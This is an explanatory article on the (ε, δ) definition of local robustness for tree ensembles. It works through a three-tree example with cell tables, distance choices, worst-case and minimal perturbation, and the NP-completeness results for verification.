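# Local robustness of tree ensembles: the (ε, δ) definition and what it means

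## Tree ensembles and small changes to their inputs

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that combines the outputs of many decision trees into one prediction. The two common kinds, random forests and gradient boosted models, are popular for tabular data such as loan applications or sensor readings. Local robustness is a property of such a model at one input. Roughly, an ensemble is (ε, δ)-robust at an input if no change to that input of size ε or less changes the output by more than δ. Tree ensembles are an odd case for this property because their output stays constant between sudden jumps as the input changes.

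### From threshold tests to a score

A decision tree takes a list of numbers, the features of the input, and compares them with fixed thresholds one at a time. The result of each comparison leads either to a particular next comparison or to a leaf, which holds the number the tree outputs. The smallest useful tree makes one comparison. For example, it might output 10 if feature a is at most 5.6 and 14 otherwise.

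Every test on the way to a leaf confines one feature to one side of a threshold. The inputs that arrive at a given leaf therefore form a box, with an interval for each feature (an unbounded one where the path has no test on that feature). This is the leaf box. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, the paper that set out gradient boosting, writes a tree as

h(x) = b₁·1(x ∈ R₁) + b₂·1(x ∈ R₂) + … + b_J·1(x ∈ R_J),

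where R₁ to R_J are the leaf boxes, b₁ to b_J are the leaf values, and 1(·) equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The boxes do not overlap and together they cover the whole input space. Exactly one term survives for any x, so the formula amounts to finding the right box and reading off its number. Some trees test a weighted sum of features instead, which gives leaf regions with slanted sides, but as Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, observe, the vast majority of work on forests uses single-feature tests. Only those appear from here on.

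A random forest averages the outputs of its trees. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, grew each tree on a random resample of the training data and let each split choose among a few randomly selected features, so that the trees would make different mistakes. He took the mean of the tree outputs to predict numbers and counted one vote per tree to predict classes. The vote is also an average if each tree outputs 1 for the class it picks and 0 for the others.

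Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another. In the simplest version in Friedman's paper, the model starts from the mean of the training targets. The first tree fits the errors that this mean leaves, the second fits the errors that remain after the first, and so on. The prediction is the mean plus the sum of all the trees' outputs.

Once trained, forests and boosted ensembles look much alike. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) describes both with one formula, f(x) = p(t₁(x) + … + t_B(x)), where t₁ to t_B are the trees and p is a final processing step. This step divides by the number of trees in a forest and turns the sums into probabilities in a boosted classifier. An ensemble's score is the sum or average of its trees' outputs, before any label is derived from it. One tree can move a boosted score further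 than a forest's, because the forest averages its trees. If an input crosses into a leaf whose value is 4 higher in one tree, the score rises by 4 in a boosted ensemble and by 0.04 in a forest of 100 trees.

With two classes, the model assigns a label by comparing the score with a single threshold. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) gives an example of a boosted model with three trees that decides loan eligibility. For an applicant with an income of 500 and an age of 40, the trees output 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72. The sum is 2.27, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts to a confidence of about 0.91. The applicant is eligible because this exceeds 0.5. The sigmoid always increases and equals 0.5 at s = 0, so checking whether the sum exceeds 0 gives the same label.

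The threshold need not be one half. Friedman's rule sets it according to how serious each kind of error is. If a false positive is three times as serious as a missed positive, the model should assign the positive label only when the estimated probability of the positive class exceeds three quarters.

With several classes, a boosted model usually computes each class's score as a separate sum of trees and predicts the class with the largest score. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses this form and breaks ties by class index.

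### A three-tree example

The following ensemble is small enough to work out by hand. It has two features, a and b, and three trees with one test each:

- Tree 1 gives 10 if a ≤ 5.6, and 14 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 8 if a ≤ 4.5, and 5 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives 2 if b ≤ 5.8, and 4 otherwise.

The score is the sum of the three outputs, as in boosting, and the label is positive only if the score exceeds 22. The input of interest is (a, b) = (5, 5), where Tree 1 gives 10, Tree 2 gives 5 and Tree 3 gives 2, so the score is 17 and the label is negative.

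Overlaying the leaf boxes of all three trees divides the plane into six rectangles. Feature a has two thresholds, which cut its axis into three intervals, and feature b has one threshold, which cuts its axis into two. Inside any one rectangle, each test in each tree gives the same result for every point.

| Feature a | Feature b | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
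| a ≤ 4.5 | b ≤ 5.8 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | negative |
| 4.5 < a ≤ 5.6 | b ≤ 5.8 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 17 | negative |
| a > 5.6 | b ≤ 5.8 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 21 | negative |
| a ≤ 4.5 | b > 5.8 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 22 | negative |
| 4.5 < a ≤ 5.6 | b > 5.8 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 19 | negative |
| a > 5.6 | b > 5.8 | 14 | 5 | 4 | 23 | positive |

The input (5, 5) lies in the second row. With b held at 5, the score stays at 17 while a is between 4.5 and 5.6, then jumps to 21 when a increases from 5.6 to 5.6001. Over a wider range of a, the score falls from 20 to 17 before rising to 21, so one can infer little about the scores within a range from the scores at its two ends.

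The label behaves differently from the score. Five of the six rows are negative. Raising only a to 5.7 or only b to 5.9 does not change the label, but doing both makes it positive. The fourth row is still negative because its score is exactly 22, and a positive label requires a score above 22.

All the tests use "at most", so a point exactly on a threshold belongs to the lower side. Starting from a = 5, lowering a by exactly 0.5 therefore changes the score, but raising it by exactly 0.6 does not. Zhao and colleagues assign such points to the upper side in their loan model. Either convention works if it is used consistently.

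### Cells, and how many there are

Each row of the table describes a cell, a box-shaped region of input space where each tree sends all inputs to one leaf, so the score is constant. Larger ensembles have the same structure. Zhao and colleagues prove that these cells, which are intersections of leaf boxes, cover the whole input space without overlapping, and that the prediction and its confidence are constant within each cell.

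The slope of a tree ensemble is therefore zero in every direction inside a cell, and it does not exist at the edge. This means one cannot follow the slope towards a different answer, as one usually can with a neural network by computing how steeply the output rises in each direction.

There are two ways to count cells. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, extend every threshold across the entire input space, which gives a regular grid. If feature j has k_j distinct thresholds, the number of grid boxes is

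(k₁ + 1) × (k₂ + 1) × … × (k_n + 1).

For the example this is (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6. Ten features with nine thresholds each already give ten billion.

The other count starts from leaves. Each cell corresponds to a choice of one leaf from each tree, so the number of leaf combinations is the product of the leaf counts, here 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Two of these are impossible because no input has both a ≤ 4.5 and a > 5.6, which leaves six. The two counts agree here only because every tree has a single test. Suppose a tree tests a ≤ 5.6 first and tests b ≤ 5.8 only when a > 5.6. The tree has three leaf boxes, but the grid has four because it also splits the region a ≤ 5.6 at b = 5.8, where the tree doesn't test b. The finer grid is still valid because the score is constant in each of its boxes.

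It is hard to predict how many combinations of leaves are impossible in a real forest. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada counted them for random forests on several small datasets by intersecting the trees one after another and dropping every empty intersection. The remaining cells were far fewer than the product of the leaf counts, but there were still more than a million after a handful of trees. Those trees were fully grown and had many leaves, so shallower trees should give fewer cells. Even so, writing out the table for a model with hundreds of trees is impractical.

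If only the label matters, many of the edges disappear. When Vidal and colleagues search for a single small tree that reproduces the labels of a whole ensemble, they discard any threshold across which the label never changes. In the example, reproducing the scores takes all six cells, but the labels don't depend on the threshold at a = 4.5. Discarding it leaves a tree with three leaves: negative if a ≤ 5.6, otherwise negative if b ≤ 5.8, otherwise positive.

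### Distance and the ball around an input

To speak of a small change, one has to say how to measure it. The default here is the largest-coordinate distance, which takes the difference in each feature and keeps the largest:

d(x, x′) = max(|x₁ − x′₁|, …, |x_n − x′_n|).

Einziger and colleagues use the largest-coordinate distance throughout their paper. For two images, it is the largest difference between any pair of corresponding pixels. The main alternatives are the sum of the differences and the straight-line distance. The coordinates of (5, 5) and (5.7, 5.9) differ by 0.7 and 0.9, so the largest-coordinate distance is 0.9, the sum is 1.6 and the straight-line distance is about 1.14.

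The ball of radius r around an input is the set of all inputs at distance r or less from it. Under the largest-coordinate distance, the ball is a square with sides of length 2r when there are two features, and a cube of higher dimension when there are more. Each feature can change by up to r independently of the others, so the total change can be large when there are many features. In a greyscale image of 784 pixels, a radius of one brightness level allows all 784 pixels to change at once, and the corners of the ball are 28 times as far from the centre in straight-line distance as the middle of a face.

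This distance suits tree ensembles because the ball and the cells are both boxes with sides parallel to the axes, so we can check whether they overlap by comparing their intervals in each feature. Around (5, 5), the ball of radius 0.4 runs from 4.6 to 5.4 in both features and lies entirely inside the cell with score 17. At radius 0.7, it runs from 4.3 to 5.7 and also reaches the cells with scores 20 and 21. At radius 1, it touches all six cells.

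### Where small changes come from

Measurement noise is the most ordinary source of small input changes, since a sensor seldom gives exactly the same reading twice, even in the same situation. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, trained ensembles to detect collisions between two vehicles from their positions, speeds, directions and rotation speeds. Their most accurate boosted model was right on 96.0 per cent of the test samples, but it stayed right under every change of less than 0.05 per reading on only 34.0 per cent of all test samples. Most readings were on a scale from 0 to 1. A sample fails this check if even one such change produces a wrong answer, so everyday noise would probably cause far fewer errors than the figure suggests. The low figure may be partly because the training data came from a simulator and contained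 no noise.

Rounding produces far smaller changes, but they can still push an input over a threshold. Computers store numbers at different precisions, and a model's precision often changes between training and use. ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* (ONNX is a format for moving trained models between programs) demonstrates this with a regression tree deliberately built to fail. When the same tree ran in two programs that rounded at different steps, the predictions differed by as much as 191. Once both programs rounded at the same step, the largest difference fell to about 0.00002. Real models will rarely have so many thresholds that rounding can push an input across, but ordinary differences between programs can cause discrepancies. ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* traces one to a program that multiplies by 1/y where another divides by y.

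An attacker may look for a small change to an input that alters the model's output. Einziger and colleagues show a boosted model that classifies an 80 km/h speed limit sign as 30 km/h, and a "turn left" sign as "ahead only", after changes of at most 3 on a scale of 256 values per pixel and colour. The altered signs look the same as the originals to the naked eye. People can also have innocent reasons for such a search. A rejected loan applicant may want to know the smallest rise in salary that would get the loan approved, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada point out that this is formally the same problem as the attacker's.

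## What the definition says

A small change to the input can come from a noisy sensor, a rounding step or an attacker, and in each case the concern is how far it can move the output. Einziger and colleagues make this precise with two definitions, one for regressors (models that predict a number) and one for classifiers (models that predict a label).

### The two definitions

A regressor f is (ε, δ)-robust at an input x if every input x′ with d(x, x′) < ε satisfies

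|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

A classifier C is ε-robust at x if every input x′ with d(x, x′) < ε satisfies

C(x′) = C(x).

The perturbation bound ε is the largest change to the input that the definition covers, and the output tolerance δ is the largest acceptable change in the output. Each has the units of the quantity it limits, so in a model of house prices ε might be a floor area and δ a sum of money. A classifier needs no δ because its label either changes or stays the same.

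A regressor is robust at x if every input closer to x than ε has an output within δ of the output at x. This includes inputs where several features change together, and inputs in the middle of the ball as well as at its corners. In the three-tree example, the score at (4, 4) is 20. With ε = 1.8 and δ = 2, moving both features by 1.7 in any of the four combinations of directions gives a score of 20 or 21, which is within the tolerance. But the point (5, 4), which is closer to (4, 4) than any of those four points, has a score of 17, so the ensemble is not robust at (4, 4).

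To deny that every nearby input behaves well is to claim that at least one does not. So a regressor fails to be (ε, δ)-robust at x exactly when there is some x′ with

d(x, x′) < ε and |f(x′) − f(x)| > δ.

Such an x′ is a counterexample, and one is enough to disprove local robustness. Even ten thousand harmless perturbations don't prove it, because an untested one might be a counterexample.

For classifiers, a counterexample is a nearby input with a different label. Einziger and colleagues replace "every nearby input keeps the label" with "there is no nearby input where some other class has a higher score", which lets a solver search for such an input. The two conditions are not quite equivalent, because if two classes tie and the model breaks ties by class index, the label can change without any class scoring strictly higher than the original one.

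### Open and closed balls

The 2019 definitions cover inputs "closer than ε", which form an open ball. Other definitions also include inputs at distance exactly ε, so they use a closed ball. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness for tree ensembles this way.

The choice between an open and a closed ball matters only when the output jumps at a distance of exactly ε from the input. This happens in the running example at (5, 5) with ε = 0.5. Every point in the open ball has a > 4.5 and a score of 17, so the ensemble is (0.5, 0)-robust there. The closed ball also contains points with a = 4.5, where the score is 20, so under that definition the ensemble is not even (0.5, 2)-robust at the same input.

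At ε = 0.6 the answer is the same for both balls, because crossing the threshold at a = 5.6 requires a change of more than 0.6.

The difference matters more when features are whole numbers. For example, "closer than 3" allows each pixel value to change by at most 2, while "at most 3" allows a change of 3.

Einziger and colleagues are inconsistent about the boundary cases. The formula they give to the solver includes inputs at distance exactly ε, and it treats an output change of exactly δ as a violation, although their definition accepts it. At δ = 0 the formula would reject every input x, because the output at x differs from itself by 0. A strict inequality for the output fixes this, but the inconsistency shows why a result reported for a round value of ε should come with the exact inequalities. From here on, the ball is closed and a change of exactly δ is acceptable.

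### Other distances

Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, give a more general form. They choose any distance Φ between inputs and any distance Ψ between outputs, and describe a violation as an input x′ with

Ψ(f(x′), f(x)) > δ while Φ(x′, x) < ε.

The usual choices, they note, are the largest-coordinate distance for Φ and the absolute difference for Ψ, which bring back the definition for regressors.

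Other choices of distance can change the meaning a good deal. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hamming distance, which counts how many features differ and ignores by how much. If one feature of (5, 5) may change, either a can take any value, which gives scores of 20 or 21, or b can take any value, which gives 19. The score changes by at most 4, and the label stays negative however extreme the new value is. If two features may change, every input is within the allowed distance.

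The definition for classifiers is also a special case, in which δ = 0 and Ψ is 0 if two labels agree and 1 if they differ. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) gives less obvious conversions between the two definitions, and the idea behind them also works for tree ensembles. A question about a regressor becomes one about a classifier with three classes, "up", "down" and "steady", whose scores are f(x′) − f(x), f(x) − f(x′) and δ. If ties go to "steady", that class wins at x′ exactly when the output has moved by at most δ. A question about a classifier becomes one about a regressor that adds up how far each rival's score exceeds the original label's, counting 0 where it doesn't. Ties aside, the label stays the same throughout the ball if this total stays at 0.

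### Robust is not the same as correct

Both definitions compare the model's output at x′ with its own output at x, not with the true answer. A model that gives the same output for every input is therefore perfectly robust, with δ = 0 for any ε. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, likewise point out that if a neural network is confidently wrong at x, the guarantee means it stays wrong nearby.

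Some definitions of robustness also require the predicted label to be correct. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) calls a tree ensemble "stable" at an input if perturbations don't change its predicted label, and "robust" only if that label is also correct. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, argue for keeping robustness and correctness separate, at least in training. A training penalty that compares perturbed outputs with the true answer also penalizes a network that is robust around an input but wrong there, so it mixes accuracy with robustness and makes the balance between them hard to control. Keeping the two separate seems right to me as a matter of definition too, but readers of papers on tree ensembles still have to check which meaning of "robust" applies.

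A failure of robustness need not be a mistake either. If a university admits everyone above a cut-off grade, two applicants with almost the same grade can rightly get different decisions. Chandra and colleagues searched near 2,200 test inputs of one tree ensemble and found 258 where a small change flipped the label. In 35 of them, the training data contained both labels within the same distance of the input, so a flip was expected. In 137, all the nearby training points shared one label, which makes the flip suspicious. The other 86 had too few training points nearby to tell. The proportions vary widely between models, and for one of the others, all 784 flips were expected.

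### How it differs from continuity

The letters ε and δ will remind many readers of continuity, and Wurm describes a network with this kind of robustness as "ε-δ-continuous" at the input. But the quantifiers differ, because robustness fixes both numbers in advance and concerns only that pair. A function is continuous at x if for every δ > 0, however small, there is some ε > 0, which may depend on δ, such that moving the input from x by at most ε changes the output by at most δ. (Calculus textbooks usually swap the two letters.)

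Neither continuity nor robustness implies the other. At (5, 5) the score is continuous, since it is constant nearby, but the ensemble is not (1, 5)-robust there because an input within distance 1 has a score of 23. At (5.6, 5), which lies on a threshold, the score is not continuous because an arbitrarily small increase in a raises it from 17 to 21. The ensemble is still (0.1, 4)-robust there.

Lipschitz continuity is a stronger requirement. It needs a single number L, the Lipschitz constant, such that

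|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs. A tree ensemble has no finite L unless its score is the same everywhere. To see this, hold b at 5 and compare a = 5.6 with a = 5.6 + h. The score differs by 4 however small h is, so the ratio of output change to input change is 4/h. That is 40 for h = 0.1 and 4,000 for h = 0.001, and it grows without limit. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) deals with a method whose convergence proof needs a finite constant, and for trees it has to replace the step function with one that joins up the leaf values.

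Most feed-forward neural networks have a finite Lipschitz constant L, as Brau and colleagues explain. When L is known, it guarantees that a change of size ε to any input moves the output by at most εL. A tree ensemble has no finite L, so this guarantee is not available for it.

A tree ensemble's output can stay exactly the same when the input changes slightly, which is rare for a smooth model. At any point inside a cell, the ensemble is (ε, 0)-robust for every ε smaller than the distance to the nearest edge. That distance is 0.5 at (5, 5) but only 0.01 at (5.59, 5). Knowing that some ε works is therefore of little use unless that ε is as large as the changes one is worried about.

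The Lipschitz inequality also has a local version, which keeps one input fixed at x and lets only x′ vary within ε. Tree ensembles can satisfy this version. At (5, 5) it holds with L = 7.5 for any ε, because the steepest possible change is a rise of 6 just beyond a distance of 0.8, and 6/0.8 = 7.5. To show that the local version differs from Lipschitz continuity, Wurm uses a function that equals x when x is rational and 0 otherwise. Starting from 0, the output never changes by more than the input does, yet the function is discontinuous at every other point.

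Casadio and colleagues show that the local inequality with constant L implies (ε, εL)-robustness, but the converse is false. The point (5.6, 5) is a counterexample, since it is (0.1, 4)-robust but the ratio 4/h is unbounded. The tolerance εL can also be loose. At (5, 5) with ε = 0.4, it is 3, although the score doesn't change.

They also compared the two requirements on neural networks for images of clothing and of traffic signs. No network they trained satisfied the Lipschitz inequality at any test image. But the networks trained towards it were (ε, δ)-robust at 100 per cent of the clothing images and 97 per cent of the traffic signs, compared with 0.5 and 0 per cent after ordinary training. These percentages depend on the values of ε, δ and L, so they are a poor guide to other settings, but they show how much easier a fixed tolerance can be to meet than the Lipschitz inequality.

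### The worst change and the nearest failure

A yes or no for one pair (ε, δ) hides how close the answer was. We can fix ε and ask for the smallest tolerance that would pass. This is the worst-case change,

δ*(ε) = max |f(x′) − f(x)| over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The maximum always exists because an ensemble has only finitely many scores. The ensemble is (ε, δ)-robust at x exactly when δ*(ε) ≤ δ. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) calls the same quantity "stability", which is unrelated to the stable labels above.

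Or we can fix δ and ask how far away the trouble starts. This is the minimal perturbation,

ε*(δ) = inf d(x, x′) over all x′ with |f(x′) − f(x)| > δ.

The infimum ("inf") is the largest number that none of these distances falls below. It is infinite if no input breaks the tolerance. For a classifier, x′ must have a different label from x. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) take this second view in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, where they describe verifying tree ensembles as finding the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, or a guaranteed lower bound on it.

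At (5, 5) in the running example, the scores within reach are as follows.

| ε | Scores within reach | δ*(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 17 | 0 |
| from 0.5 to 0.6 | 17, 20 | 3 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 17, 20, 21 | 4 |
| above 0.8 | 17, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23 | 6 |

Reading the table from right to left gives ε*(δ), the distance at which a tolerance of δ first fails. It is 0.5 for δ < 3, 0.6 for 3 ≤ δ < 4, and 0.8 for 4 ≤ δ < 6. No perturbation breaks a tolerance of 6 or more. The value 5 never appears in the last column because the cells with scores 22 and 23 come within reach at the same distance.

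The two functions describe the same staircase. The ensemble is (ε, δ)-robust if ε is below ε*(δ) and not robust if ε is above it. If they are equal, the answer depends on whether a perturbation of exactly that size can change the score by more than δ. For δ = 2 it can, since lowering a by exactly 0.5 changes the score by 3, but for δ = 3 it can't, since a has to rise by more than 0.6. With an open ball, the ensemble is robust exactly when ε ≤ ε*(δ).

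One counterexample bounds both functions. The point (5.7, 5) is 0.7 away and the score there differs by 4, so δ*(0.7) is at least 4 and ε*(3) is at most 0.7. A proof of robustness gives bounds in the opposite direction. A proof that the ensemble is (0.4, 2)-robust, for example, shows that δ*(0.4) is at most 2 and ε*(2) is at least 0.4.

A program that returns only yes or no for a given pair (ε, δ) can therefore find ε*(δ) to any precision by repeatedly halving an interval. This works because increasing ε never decreases δ*. With δ = 2 and a starting interval from 0 to 1, for example, the check fails at ε = 0.5 and passes at 0.25 and 0.375. After ten checks, the interval is less than 0.001 wide. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) suggests such a search for neural networks.

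### From a tolerance to a label

The definition bounds changes in the score, but often the label is what matters. With two classes, the bound can also guarantee that the label stays the same. Under a threshold t, an input's label is positive if its score exceeds t and negative otherwise. If the model is (ε, δ)-robust at x, a negative label stays negative under every change within ε when f(x) + δ ≤ t, and a positive label stays positive when f(x) − δ > t.

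At (5, 5) the score is 17 and the threshold is 22, so any tolerance up to 5 keeps the label negative. Since δ*(0.8) = 4, the label stays negative for ε = 0.8. Above that, δ* jumps to 6, and the label does become positive at points such as (5.7, 5.9).

The tolerance can also be stricter than the label requires, because it limits changes in both directions. At (4, 5) the score is 20, which is 2 below the threshold, so the label is negative. With ε = 1 the ensemble can reach scores of 17, 19, 20 and 22. The fall to 17 is a change of 3, which exceeds a tolerance of 2, but the label stays negative because only a score above 22 would change it.

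With several classes there is no fixed threshold, and the top score and its rivals can all move. Write F₁ to F_c for the class scores and let y be the top class at x. Suppose that F_y leads every other score by more than 2δ, and that no change within ε moves any class score by more than δ. Then for every x′ in the ball and every rival class j,

F_y(x′) ≥ F_y(x) − δ and F_j(x′) ≤ F_j(x) + δ.

Subtracting one from the other gives

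F_y(x′) − F_j(x′) ≥ F_y(x) − F_j(x) − 2δ > 0,

so y is still the top class at x′. The factor of 2 is there because the leader can fall while a rival rises. If the scores are 9, 6 and 1 and each can move by 1, the worst case is 8 against 7 and the label holds. If each can move by 2, the worst case is 7 against 8. A lead of exactly 2δ could end in a tie, hence "more than".

Brau and colleagues use the same reasoning to guarantee robustness for neural networks with a known Lipschitz constant L. When distances between inputs and between scores are both measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, their guaranteed radius is the lead divided by 2L, because a change of that size moves each score by at most half the lead.

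The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the scores 9 and 6 both rise by 2 when a certain feature crosses a threshold, and nothing else changes within ε. The condition fails because the lead of 3 is less than twice the change of 2, but the new scores are 11 and 8, so the label stays the same. Tracking the lead F_y − F_j instead of the two scores separately avoids such false alarms. This is easy to set up for tree ensembles because the lead is also the score of a tree ensemble, which consists of the trees of class y plus copies of the class j trees whose leaf values have their signs reversed. The label stays the same if this score stays above 0 for every rival.

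Another sufficient condition applies to models that turn their scores into probabilities adding up to 1. Casadio and colleagues point out that if a class's probability stays above one half everywhere in the ball, that class always has the highest probability there, since the others share less than one half. With three or more classes this is again stricter than necessary, because a class can win with 0.4 against 0.3 and 0.3.

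Their experiments also show that if the tolerance is too wide, (ε, δ)-robustness can be a poor guide to whether labels stay correct. The clothing network that was (ε, δ)-robust at 100 per cent of the test images kept the correct label throughout the ball at only 34 per cent of them. For traffic signs, the figures were 97 and 4.5 per cent. The label figures count images that the networks misclassified even before perturbation as failures, so the tolerance may not explain the whole gap.

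### The same letters in other papers

Here ε refers to the input and δ to the output, as in the work of Einziger and colleagues and in *gRoMA* (2023), which describes a tool for neural networks. In *gRoMA*, δ bounds the output even where the tool computes a probability. The notation is not standard, however. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* uses δ for the input and ε for the output, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats that version. In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026), δ sets the size of a change to the model's own weights, and the input is unchanged.

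Naik and colleagues use ε and δ in two ways in the same paper. In their definition of sensitivity, δ bounds the input change and ε bounds the output change. Later they estimate how many regions of the input space are sensitive, using ε for the maximum relative error of the estimate and δ for the probability of exceeding it. With both set to 0.1, as in their experiments, the estimate is within 10 per cent of the true count with at least 90 per cent probability. In a statement about robustness, the same values would mean that changing each feature by up to 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.1.

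Differential privacy, which limits what a published result can reveal about any one person in a dataset, has an unrelated (ε, δ) definition. Under that definition, adding or removing one person's record may raise the probability of any set of results to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small δ.

| Where | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Here; Einziger and colleagues; *gRoMA* | bound on the input change | tolerance for the output change |
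| Calculus textbooks; *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*; Naik and colleagues on sensitivity | tolerance for the output change | bound on the input change |
| Brau and colleagues | bound on the input change | the perturbation itself, with one entry per feature |
| Some probabilistic definitions of robustness | bound on the input change | permitted probability of failure (η here) |
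| Naik and colleagues on counting | relative error of an estimate | probability that the error is larger |
| Differential privacy | limit on the ratio between two probabilities, as an exponent | small allowance added to that limit |

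## Choosing the size of the perturbation and the tolerance

The definition allows any ε, δ and distance, so someone has to choose all three before a result is meaningful. The perturbation bound should cover the changes that inputs will undergo and as few others as possible. The tolerance should separate the output changes that matter from those that don't.

### What each distance allows

The usual distances belong to one family. If c₁ to c_n are the sizes of the changes in the n features, the p-norm distance is

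(c₁^p + … + c_n^p)^(1/p).

The Lp distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the features for p = 1 and the straight-line (Euclidean) distance for p = 2. As p grows, it approaches the largest absolute change in any single feature, so p = ∞ denotes that largest change. By convention, p = 0 denotes the number of features that change.

Under the largest-coordinate distance, every feature can move by ε at once. Under the sum of absolute changes, the total movement is limited to ε, so if one feature moves by ε, the others can't move. The straight-line distance is between these two and lets two features each move by about 0.71ε. Counting the changed features limits how many can move but not how far.

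Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, give a simple way to find how far an input is from a box under any of these distances. Each coordinate outside the box's interval moves to the nearer end of that interval, and the others stay where they are. The distance to the resulting point is the answer. From (5, 5) in the three-tree example, the other cells lie at these distances:

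| Score of the cell | Change in a | Change in b | Largest coordinate | Straight line | Sum | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 21 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 19 | 0 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 22 | −0.5 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 23 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2 |

An increase has to be slightly larger than shown to cross the threshold.

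The label becomes positive only in the cell with score 23, so it stays negative for ε up to 0.8 under the largest-coordinate distance, 1.0 under the straight-line distance and 1.4 under the sum. For the same ε, the largest-coordinate distance is the strictest of the three because its ball contains the other two.

People use different values of ε with different distances, so no distance is safest in general. Suppose an image has 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a straight-line change of 2.8, while turning one pixel from black to white is a change of only 1. A model that withstands every change of up to 0.1 per pixel may still fail when one pixel turns from black to white. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model robust under the largest-coordinate distance can be vulnerable to other kinds of invisible change. When a perturbation can reach only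 a few features, they suggest measuring its size by the number of features it changes.

### How the distance affects the difficulty of checking

The choice of distance can also determine whether an exact check is practical. Wang and colleagues show this for ensembles of decision stumps, which are trees with one split. The three-tree example is such an ensemble. Each tree tests a single feature, so the score is the sum of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b. The a part is 18, 15 or 19, depending on the interval containing a, and the b part is 2 or 4.

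With the largest-coordinate distance, each feature can change by up to ε regardless of the other, so we can find the worst case for each part separately. At (5, 5) with ε = 1, the a part can rise by 4 and the b part by 2. Neither can fall, so the worst-case change is 6. If the distance instead counts changed features, we find the largest rise each feature can cause and add up as many of the largest as the bound allows, then do the same for falls. Both methods run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the ensemble's size.

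For every p strictly between 0 and ∞, Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. When the changes are summed, the rise of 4 from feature a uses just over 0.6 and the rise of 2 from feature b just over 0.8, so a budget of 1 allows either but not both. With hundreds of features, choosing the best set of rises is the knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items.

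The proof turns any knapsack problem into an ensemble. An item of weight w and value v becomes a feature with one tree, which lowers the score by v once the feature rises by w^(1/p). For a bag of capacity C, ε is C^(1/p). Raising a set of features to their thresholds stays within ε exactly when the matching items fit in the bag. A fast exact checker would therefore solve the knapsack problem.

The choice of p-norm matters less for other models. Wang and colleagues show that verifying a single tree takes linear time under any p-norm, while verifying ensembles of deeper trees is NP-complete under all of them. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* considers an easier case, majority votes in which different trees' thresholds on the same feature are more than 2ε apart. An attacker can then target each tree separately, and every tree has one vote, so the smallest perturbation that changes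 the majority targets the trees that need the smallest changes, which can be found quickly for any p.

In a boosted model with the same spacing, trees contribute different amounts, so checking robustness is again a knapsack problem. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that checking such models is NP-hard for whole-number values of p. Its theorem also includes p = 0, but this is hard to reconcile with the sorting method, because the proof uses one-split trees on separate features, and sorting solves that case.

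### Features with different units

A single ε on raw features treats a one-unit change in each feature as equally large. This is a problem for data like those in Kumar (2026), *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*. Lateral spreading is the permanent sideways movement of ground during an earthquake. The data describe each site by its groundwater depth (0.37 to 6.05 metres), its distance from the nearest free face, such as a riverbank (0 to 3.29 kilometres), its slope (0 to 10.92 per cent) and its peak shaking (0.33 to 0.57 g). An ε of 0.1 would let groundwater depth change by less than 2 per cent of its range, but peak shaking by 42 per cent. Recording the distance in metres instead of kilometres would shrink its allowed change from 100 metres to 10 centimetres.

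Feature scale is easy to overlook with trees. As Einziger and colleagues note, boosted models don't need normalized features, so a model can work well in raw units that make a single ε meaningless.

*Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2021) scales every feature to run from 0 to 1, so ε is a fraction of the feature's range. But the range depends on the most extreme values, so if one loan applicant earns 10 million, ε = 0.01 lets every applicant's income move by about 100,000. If noise is the concern, dividing each feature by its typical measurement error gives ε a clearer meaning.

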